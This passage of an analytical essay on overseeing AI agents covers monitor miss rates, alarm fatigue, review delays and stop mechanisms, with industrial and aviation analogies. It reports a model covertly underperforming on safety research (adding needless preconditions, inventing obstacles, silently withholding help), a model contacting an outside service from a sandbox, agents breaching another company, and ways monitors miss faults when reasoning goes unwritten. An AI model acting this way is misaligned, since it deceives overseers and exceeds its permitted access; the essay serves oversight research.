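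However, the estimates count only dedicated safety review. The engineer who asked for the repair also reads the agent's final message and perhaps its code. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists informal monitoring during ordinary use and monitoring of proposed code changes separately from the automatic offline monitoring of its coding tool. People probably read far more than one transcript in a million, but most of these readers want to know whether the code works.

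### Why a low share is hard to interpret

Pistillo and colleagues treat these tiny shares as evidence that review is passing from people to AI. They are clearly right about who does the work, but the shares alone don't show how many faults the review misses.

A developer could not greatly increase the share of transcripts that people read. Reading 1% of 50 million transcripts a week, at ten minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours a week, or about 2,000 people working full-time. The share also falls when agents do more. If Anthropic's agents produced twice as many transcripts next year and people still read 50 a week, the share would halve even if the monitor and filter worked just as well.

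Consider two imaginary developers whose reviewers each read 50 transcripts a week.

| Per week | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50 million | 50 million |
| Transcripts with a serious fault | 40 | 4,000 |
| Transcripts that people read | 50 | 50 |
| Serious faults among those | 40 | 40 |
| Share that people read | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 99% |

At both Developer A and Developer B, four in five of the transcripts that reviewers open contain a serious fault. The reviewers therefore can't tell from those transcripts that Developer A's monitor filters very well while Developer B's misses almost all serious faults.

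To find out how many serious cases the system misses, somebody has to read transcripts that it did not pass on. The discarded flags are the obvious place to start. Anthropic's figures imply about 99,950 of them a week. If reviewers read a random 300 and found nothing serious, then by the rule of three the rate of serious cases could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,000 a week. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the limit would fall to about 100 a week. A team that now reads 50 transcripts a week could read that many over time, though it would be a lot of work. Among the 50 million or more transcripts without a flag, 500,000 could still be faulty after 300 clean ones, so a developer needs other methods for these, such as inserting known faults.

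The losses at each stage also multiply. The share of faults that a person finally recognises is

coverage × share the monitor flags × share the filter passes on × share the reviewer recognises

Suppose the four values are 99.9%, 80%, 50% and 90%, of which only the first is a published figure. Their product is 36%, so nearly two-thirds of faults go unrecognised. Extending coverage from 99.9% to 100% would make almost no difference. If the filter passed on 80% of the real faults it received instead of 50%, the total would rise to 58%.

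According to Infobae, Anthropic measures its oversight by how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how quickly they work and how often they escalate. A monitor could do well on all three measures and still miss most faults. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and they would be well placed to sample what the monitors don't escalate.

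### Agreement with employee reports

OpenAI offered some evidence about missed faults. According to IT Brief UK, the company's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and it found further incidents that might otherwise have been missed. Failing to flag the reported interactions would have shown that the monitor needed work, but flagging them is less informative because people tend to report conspicuous faults, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

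Suppose agents commit 1,000 faults, 500 conspicuous and 500 subtle. The monitor catches all the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Employees report 50 faults, all conspicuous. The monitor has flagged all 50, but it has missed 450 of the 1,000 faults, a miss rate of 45%. If the 50 reports had been a random sample of all faults, flagging all 50 would have put the miss rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

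The further incidents show that the monitor catches faults that staff don't report, but not how many faults both missed. The red-teaming exercises could be more useful for measuring what the monitor misses, because the people who ran them know what they staged and can count the cases that raised no alert.

### A fault that staff noticed first

Five months after OpenAI published its comparison, its researchers began to notice a fault in GPT-6 Astra that the monitors had mostly missed. When staff used the model for research on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), it added unnecessary preconditions, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. OpenAI first identified the pattern on 20 August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the company's findings. One researcher's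 project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days with Astra, then advanced quickly after a switch to another model.

OpenAI published its own account, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, in November. In most of the sessions that troubled researchers, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

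To find out whether the researchers were right, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the variable and function names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI scored Astra's work on both versions against a list of items hidden from the model. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

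OpenAI next removed the transcripts in which the reason for the poor work was visible, one group after another.

| Transcripts left in the comparison | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| No open refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for a decision to hold back would have missed most of the effect, since 4.7 points of the gap remained after excluding transcripts that contained one. Ethical doubt was a much better sign, but it was also common. In employees' everyday use, it appeared in 7.9% of chains of thought on safety-related tasks, compared with 2.9% on capabilities work. A monitor that flagged every instance would flag about 79 in a thousand safety transcripts. Anthropic's offline monitor flags one or two in a thousand, and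 people already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts it flags.

Even a careful reader would have struggled to identify the fault from a single transcript. Astra also failed to complete 84% of the items in the capabilities version, so a single failure did not prove a fault. The fault was measurable only across many tasks. A tester needs roughly 540 items in each version to distinguish a 10% completion rate from a 16% one, with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, assuming that the items are independent. A system that rates the severity of each transcript and forwards the worst ones cannot make this comparison, however good its monitor is.

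Automated review helped once people knew what to look for. When OpenAI searched the records of employees' everyday use, it found that Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI thinks the true rate for safety and alignment requests may be higher, because much of the underperformance in the paired tasks occurred without any explicit statement of a decision to withhold help.

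The cause remains uncertain. IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. When developers instructed Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. The gap had also grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives scores for its work. In certain tests, one automated grader used at that stage scored covert underperformance somewhat higher than either refusal or full effort, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was responsible. It also could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

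Outside commentators disagree about how sinister this is. thezvi calls silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks safety tasks resemble tasks the model has learned to refuse but aren't explicit enough to trigger an open refusal. Whatever the cause, if Astra leaves out part of an experiment without saying so, the researcher may conclude that a sound method doesn't work.

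The case also limits what we can conclude today from OpenAI's March comparison. The monitor may have caught everything that employees reported about earlier models, but Astra had a fault that those models apparently lacked. A new model version is therefore a reason to retest the monitor as well as the model. Staff noticed the problem because they had some idea how the work should go and could try the same job on another model. A developer could make that comparison routinely by giving a small sample of real tasks to two models each week and investigating when one does unexpectedly badly.

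### As reasoning becomes less dependable

Both the monitors and OpenAI's later search of its records relied partly on what the model wrote while it worked. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring this text as a promising way to detect an intent to misbehave. The paper cautions that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and that the ability to monitor the text might be fragile. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions in building a model affect that ability.

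By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had evidence that visible reasoning was becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded from pre-release tests of advanced models that many of the properties that allow agents to be monitored were weakening, some faster than expected. Models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps and are better able to leave something out of what they write when asked, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The evidence that models can leave things out comes from tests with explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful.

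If agents write down less of their reasoning, a monitor can miss a larger share of faults even though the monitor itself hasn't changed. The developer might not notice, because fewer flags would look like better behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. A developer can measure how much a monitor depends on the reasoning by running it twice on the same known faults, once with the chain of thought and once without. If it caught 80% with the chain of thought and 45% without, detection could fall by 35 percentage points if agents stopped writing their reasoning down.

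The loss would be greater for some faults than for others. The upload of the confidential log would still appear among the agent's commands, whatever the agent had written about it. But when an agent leaves work undone, there may be no suspicious command to find, so the developer has to compare results across tasks, as OpenAI did with its paired versions.

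## Alarm volume and the time a person has to respond

Suppose an AI developer's agents produce a million transcripts in a week, and ten of them contain a serious fault. The monitor catches 90% of the faulty transcripts and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Reviewers receive nine correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,009 takes about 168 hours, roughly a week's work for four people. They find one serious fault for about every 19 hours of reading.

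Catching all ten faults would add only one flag. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 fault-free transcripts would raise 11 false flags for each correct one.

### What a higher threshold costs

The developer can reduce this workload by raising the monitor's threshold, but it will then miss more faults. The table assumes that the scores of sound and faulty transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to match the monitor above.

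| False alarm rate | Flags per week | Hours of reading | Real faults caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,010 | 1,668 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 168 | 9.0 |
| 0.01% | 107 | 18 | 7.4 |
| 0.001% | 15 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Lowering the alarm threshold finds more faults, but each extra fault takes longer to find. Letting the false alarm rate rise from 0.001% to 0.01% adds 15 hours of reading and finds two more faults. Going on to 0.1% adds another 150 hours and finds 1.6 more, or about 96 hours per fault. The step to 1% takes almost 1,900 hours per extra fault. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, that is more than $110,000 per fault, which is well worth spending to find one that could leak a customer database but far too much for one that wastes an afternoon.

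These figures assume that somebody reads every flag. A team with only 40 hours a week can read 240 of the 1,009. It finds about two real faults if it picks flags at random, and about eight if it reads the 240 with the highest scores. An overloaded team can therefore catch more faults by raising the threshold or sorting the queue by score.

A second monitor can also reduce the number of flags before a person sees them. Suppose it passes on 95% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms. Reviewers then get 59 flags, which take ten hours to read and contain 8.6 real faults on average. That is less reading time and more real faults than in the 0.01% row of the table, provided the two monitors don't share blind spots.

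OpenAI's system works in stages like this. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the company's October description, lists them:

1. Lightweight classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
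3. An investigating agent can go through the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers did not mark, so it can find some of what they missed. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

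### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

The workload calculation assumes that the thousandth flag gets the same attention as the first. Experience with hospital alarms gives reason to doubt that. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports that bedside monitors for 461 adults in five intensive care units produced 2,558,760 alarms over 31 days. Most appeared only on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

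The researchers also examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them to be false. That share applies only to the six types of rhythm alarm they checked, not to all 2.5 million alarms. Some of the true alarms were not useful either, since a monitor can correctly detect a brief change that needs no treatment.

People who hear many needless alarms tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for a 2015 study and found that the nurses reacted more slowly when their patients had set off many needless alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a busy shift might explain part of the delay. It still suggests that a false flag may delay the response to a real one, in addition to taking up the ten minutes someone spends reading it.

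Hospitals have had some success in reducing alarms. At a children's bone marrow transplant unit in Cincinnati, staff set alarm limits by each patient's age, replaced electrodes and reviewed settings daily, and took patients off the monitor when they no longer needed it. Dandoy and colleagues reported in late 2014 that the median number of alarms per patient per day fell from 180 to 40. The study had no control group. A later randomised trial, published by Bonafide and colleagues in 2018, tested a lighter measure: staff discussed the patients with the most alarms at a daily safety meeting. Alarms fell for the patients they discussed, but not for the units as a whole.

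The difference is plausible because staff in Cincinnati changed the settings for everybody and removed unnecessary monitoring, while the meetings dealt with a few patients at a time. An AI developer that only corrects the noisiest agent each week might see the same disappointing total. Neither hospital study had nearly enough patients to show whether fewer alarms saved lives or led staff to miss emergencies.

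### Limits on alarms in a control room

Chemical plants and refineries have had numerical limits on alarms for years. The best-known come from EEMUA 191, a British guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, it recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, which has similar figures, about 150 alarms a day per operator is acceptable, about 300 is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Both sets of limits rest more on industrial experience than on experiments, and *Alarm management* suggests that many hazardous sites would struggle to meet the EEMUA ones.

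The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 was a major reason for such limits. Lightning had started a fire that morning and disrupted several units. Roughly five hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms.

The operators could not tell which alarms mattered. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* reports that the refinery had configured 87% of its alarms as "high" priority, whereas ISA-18.2 suggests about 5% for the top level. If nearly every alarm is marked urgent, the label doesn't help an operator choose what to do first, and an operator who gets an alarm every two or three seconds has no time to work it out.

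The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists excessive alarms as one cause among several. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, the refinery had made a modification without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had time to discover that the valve was shut.

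A 1998 explosion at a gas plant in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, reports that the operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day, and at 12 a minute during one incident. The usual rate was only slightly above the manageable level in ISA-18.2. So a tolerable number of alarms may not protect anyone if staff have learned that most of them are pointless.

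HSE's advice therefore covers the content of alarms as well as their number. Its *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm be relevant to the operator and have a defined response. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, likewise concluded from Milford Haven that plants should document the response to each alarm and limit the total to what one operator can monitor.

An AI developer could apply the same rule to each kind of flag. For "agent uploaded a file to an outside website", the response might be to pause the agent, check whether the file was confidential, and contact the engineer who started the job. If nobody can name a response to a kind of flag, those flags probably belong in a weekly report instead of the queue.

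### How a full queue delays a response

The 1,009 weekly flags in the first example average one every ten minutes, which just meets the EEMUA limit for a control room. But each flag also takes ten minutes to read. With one reviewer on duty at all times, that reviewer would be busy 100% of the time, and uneven arrivals would create a backlog that never cleared.

Queueing theory gives the delay for lighter loads. If flags arrive at random, each takes the same time *s* to review, and the desk is busy for a fraction ρ (rho) of the time, then

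average wait before review = *s* × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

| Share of time the desk is busy | Average wait, at ten minutes per flag |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

When reviewers go from 80% busy to 99% busy, they handle less than a quarter more flags, but the wait becomes 25 times as long. Having reviewers idle for a fifth of their shift keeps the wait short for urgent flags, and filling that time with other work could delay the response. The developer can also have reviewers take urgent flags first, if the monitor can identify them.

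During an incident, one fault can set off hundreds of flags at once. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week. The backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. They argue that governments should treat a sudden increase in review times as a warning, because the agents could keep acting while flags await review.

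As a forecast, 100 weeks is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic's staff read fifty transcripts a week in normal times, but they may be able to read many more. At ten minutes each, 21 people could read 5,000 transcripts in a 40-hour week, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company might speed up in an emergency. Many of the flags would also have the same cause. If 4,000 came from one training run, reading a few might be enough to justify stopping the run. But even one week is a long time if the agents are still working.

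### Process safety time

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how soon the harm would occur. A person can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to review + time to act < time before harm

Process engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time, which is the time between the initial failure and the accident that follows if nobody intervenes.

Suppose a stuck valve makes a tank fill by 1% of its volume a minute. The alarm sounds at 90%, ten minutes before the tank overflows. The operator takes two minutes to notice the alarm, four to work out the cause and two to close another valve, which leaves two minutes to spare. If the tank filled twice as fast, it would overflow five minutes after the alarm, while the operator was still looking for the cause.

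HSE advises plants to set alarm levels so that operators have enough time to carry out their response before the situation escalates. In the faster case, the plant could lower the alarm to 80% and recover the ten minutes. But the tank may often reach 80% in normal use, and each time the operator would get a false alarm. Lowering the threshold on an AI monitor likewise gives people more time to respond but produces more alarms.

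Even when there is enough time, engineers don't assume that the operator will succeed. In the usual practice under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, an alarm with a trained operator can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes that the operator fails one time in ten. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, if a plant claims more, the alarm system, including the operator, becomes a safety-related system and needs a safety integrity level. This is a formal grade of reliability, which is hard to demonstrate for a person.

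If the valve sticks once every ten years, the credit for the operator's response reduces overflows to one a century. Getting down to one in 10,000 years takes another hundredfold reduction, typically from an automatic trip that closes the inlet at, say, 95% full without waiting for the operator. The trip needs its own level sensor, because a single broken sensor could otherwise disable both the alarm and the trip.

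An automatic trip is also the right choice when a hazard develops too fast for a person to respond. Nuclear engineers often go further and design plants that need no operator action for the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, so nobody has to rush a diagnosis.

A developer that relies on its reviewers to stop 99% of flagged faults in time is assuming a failure rate one-tenth of what plants normally assume for an operator with a written response. That assumption might be right, but the developer would need measurements to justify it.

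### Überlingen and the rule for conflicting instructions

Automatic systems and people can also give opposite instructions when only seconds are left. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance had disabled a visual warning that would have shown him the conflict, and he noticed it late.

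Both planes carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that their advice sends the planes in opposite directions. German investigators reconstructed the last minute in their 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
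| 36 | TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 0 | The planes collide while both are descending |

The cargo crew followed TCAS while the Russian crew followed the controller. All 71 people on the two planes died. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised because the system did not send its advice to the ground. The international rules of the time were not clear enough about which instruction took priority, and the Russian crew had to choose in about half a minute.

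In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against its advice. A controller can see traffic that TCAS can't, but TCAS has more recent information about the two planes and coordinates their escape. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, that coordination is lost, so the rule has to be the same for everyone and pilots have to know it in advance.

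In most aircraft the pilot still carries out the manoeuvre by hand, but the rule removes the deliberation, because there is no time for it. An AI developer faces a milder form of the same problem when a monitor signals that a job should stop and an engineer thinks the job is harmless.

### The September incident at OpenAI

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. According to company timings quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and somebody stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

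The first two steps were fast, but the whole sequence still took up to 2 hours 48 minutes, almost 90% of it after the reviewer had opened the case. A monitor twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and they eventually stopped it by hand.

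In August, OpenAI had announced that when an alert suggested a violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Help Net Security reports that this rule covered all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It probably applied to the September run, in which case staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the trouble began.

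The rule is sensible. At Milford Haven, staff kept a unit going when they should have shut it down, and people in that position usually know what a shutdown will cost but not what it will prevent. If the default is to pause, whoever wants to continue has to justify it. But the default only works if somebody keeps track of the time and knows that the decision is theirs, as a pilot does on hearing "climb".

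How much the 2.5 hours mattered depends on how long it takes for harm to occur, which varies enormously. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later ran the records of that incident through its newer monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach. A decision that took 2.5 hours would still have come early enough.

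That result deserves some caution. OpenAI ran the replay itself, after it knew what had happened, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI has not published any independent validation. During the real incident, the company had no such monitors running on those evaluations. Another agent might have needed minutes instead of 30 hours.

### A halt within 35 seconds

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Control Room gives each research job an identification number when the job starts. The job sends this number with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A researcher or a monitor can withdraw permission, and after at most 35 seconds the job gets no more output from any model. The delay exists because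 the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

The company put the check where the models run because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. A stop command that relied on that code could fail if the code was broken. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research job itself may continue after the stop, but without new output from the model. A script that an agent had already started could presumably keep running, so responders still need to check for one.

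The next table sets the September timings beside OpenAI's limits.

| Step | September incident | OpenAI's stated aim or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Within 15 minutes | 30 minutes after a concern surfaces |
| Review the alert and decide | 3 minutes to open it, then most of 2.5 hours | 30 minutes for the most serious alerts |
| Carry out the stop | By hand, included in the 2.5 hours | 35 seconds after the order |

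If every step took as long as the aims and limits allow, the total would be just over an hour, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of it. The limit starts only when Control Room receives an order. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not state how long an order takes to arrive after a monitor or person finds a problem. Control Room would have greatly shortened the September incident if a monitor had sent the order, but it would have made little difference if people had still spent two hours deciding.

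The gain is therefore largest when software makes the decision. An agent that takes an action every five seconds can take 1,800 in 2.5 hours and seven in 35 seconds. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it wanted its monitors to be able to shut down activity on their own when a problem was serious enough. Control Room accepts shutdown commands from monitors. A monitor that blocks a single action is even faster, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the agent generally continues afterwards and can try something else.

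### The cost of stopping the wrong job

Suppose the developer in the first example let its monitor stop a job at every flag, and each wrong stop cost $2,000 in lost computing and staff time. The 1,000 false flags would cost $2 million a week, or about $220,000 for each of the nine real faults. With the second monitor in place, 50 wrong stops a week would cost $100,000, or about $12,000 per real fault.

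Let *q* be the probability that a flag is real, *C* the cost of a wrong stop and *H* the harm that a correct one prevents. Stopping is worthwhile on average when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which gives

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a correct stop prevents $100,000 of harm, the monitor should stop a job when the flag has at least a 2% chance of being real. The first monitor's flags are below that threshold, at 0.9%, but those that survive the second monitor are well above it, at about 15%. For a fault that could do $10 million of damage, the threshold drops to 0.02%, so stopping at every flag would be worthwhile. A developer can therefore let monitors stop jobs for the most severe categories of fault first and leave the rest to people.

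Pausing a job without losing its progress costs less than stopping it. If a pause costs $200 instead of $2,000, a 0.2% chance of a real fault is enough to justify it in the $100,000 case, and even the first monitor's flags meet that threshold. But then 1,000 sound jobs a week sit idle until someone reviews them. Slow reviews no longer give a faulty agent more time to act, but they do delay everyone else's work. If the queue is several hours long, the cost of a pause will soon rise above $200, and engineers will start asking for exemptions.

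Industrial plants reduce false trips (unnecessary automatic shutdowns) by requiring sensors to agree. A common arrangement has three sensors and trips when any two signal an emergency. If each sensor independently gives a false signal 1% of the time and misses a real emergency 5% of the time, this two-out-of-three voting lowers the false trip rate to 0.03% and the miss rate to 0.7%. Three AI monitors could vote the same way, but the improvement would be much smaller if they shared blind spots. Requiring agreement between two different kinds of evidence, such as the agent's transcript and the network records, would be safer.

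OpenAI has not disclosed how many jobs Control Room has terminated or how many false alerts led to an intervention, according to CIOL. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the system stops the wrong jobs too often, or flags jobs so rarely that the 35 seconds seldom matter.

OpenAI has deliberately accepted one expensive kind of wrong stop. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests for model output until the service returns, so a single failure can halt the company's research on its most advanced models. Engineers call this failing closed. It is reasonable for research, where an outage wastes time and money, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital's AI system if doctors had nothing to fall back on, because a sudden stop could also injure someone.

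## How well people catch rare faults when supervising automation

In the retailer's example, the supervisor was assumed to wrongly dismiss one in ten of the real faults in her queue. Her actual miss rate would depend on how long she had been reading, how rare the faults were, how reliable the assistant had seemed so far, and whether she still answered customers herself often enough to recognize a good answer. Psychologists have studied each of these influences separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

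### Declining attention

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank clock face. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in the 1,800 movements of each half-hour. The test lasted two hours, and Mackworth published the results in 1948.

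The men missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then hardly changed, and was 28% in the last half-hour. Most of the decline in performance therefore happened within an hour, long before a normal shift would end.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember pooled 42 later studies and confirmed that people get worse at telling signals from non-signals the longer they watch. The size of the decline depended on how fast events came and on whether watchers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, as a reviewer does when checking transcripts against a policy. More recent researchers have argued that part of the apparent decline comes from caution, because as people learn that signals are rare, they want stronger evidence before they report one.

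### Missing rare targets

Even people who aren't tired can miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this effect of rarity in *Nature* in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Twelve volunteers looked for tools among other overlapping objects on a screen.

| Share of screens with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
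| 1% | 30% |

The tools were equally visible in all three conditions, but volunteers gave up the search sooner when most screens had no tool. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that many of the misses were hasty key presses, which largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later used more realistic images and found that a good part of the effect remained even when people could make corrections.

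An operator who tests reviewers on a set in which half the items are faulty will therefore probably underestimate their miss rate. The finding is also a reason to filter items before people review them. In the retailer's example, 1% of all answers were faulty, but 14% of flagged answers were. If Wolfe's figures carried over, the supervisor would miss about 15% of the faults in her queue, compared with 30% if she read everything. Filtering doesn't help her catch faults the monitor never flagged, and she may stop looking for those.

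### Reduced checking of reliable automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this last problem in 1993. They had 24 people use a simple flight simulator, steering by hand and managing the fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the participant was supposed to catch it.

Some participants supervised automation that switched every ten minutes between catching 88% of engine faults and catching 56%. They detected about 82% of its failures, while participants whose automation's reliability stayed constant detected about a third.

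In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures, so they were able to see the faults. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they put their attention where it seemed most useful. Researchers call this automation complacency. Despite the name, it can be a reasonable response to having three tasks, but it becomes dangerous if the rare failure is a serious one.

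### Loss of skill

People may also lose the ability to do work that a machine has taken over. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres adopted it. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

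*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports on 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other differences. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and a change in season or patient mix might explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

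A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real improvement in the less experienced group between the periods before and after AI.

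The two results don't necessarily conflict. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as bad as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had begun to miss the smallest ones. Deskilling within a few months is plausible but far from established.

A study of airline pilots suggests that some skills fade sooner than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. Most still handled the controls and scanned the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewers of AI systems mostly need the kind of skills that gave the pilots more trouble.

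### Air France 447

Gaube and colleagues distinguish two jobs that are often called oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the automation fails or reaches its limits, as in Air France flight 447, where the handover failed. In error detection, the person has to notice that something is wrong while the automation keeps running.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The two co-pilots noticed at once and one took the controls, so neither inattention nor the rarity of the event delayed detection. He then pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

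The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the crew did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and never recognised the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain, who had been resting, returned after about a minute and a half and did not recognise it either. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but by the time they were correct again, the crew no longer trusted or understood what they saw.

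The BEA also described what the crew had to work with:

- Neither co-pilot had practised handling the plane manually at high altitude, or dealing with unreliable airspeed there.
- When the airspeed readings failed, the plane's computers also withdrew their normal protection against stalling.
- The cockpit had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall.
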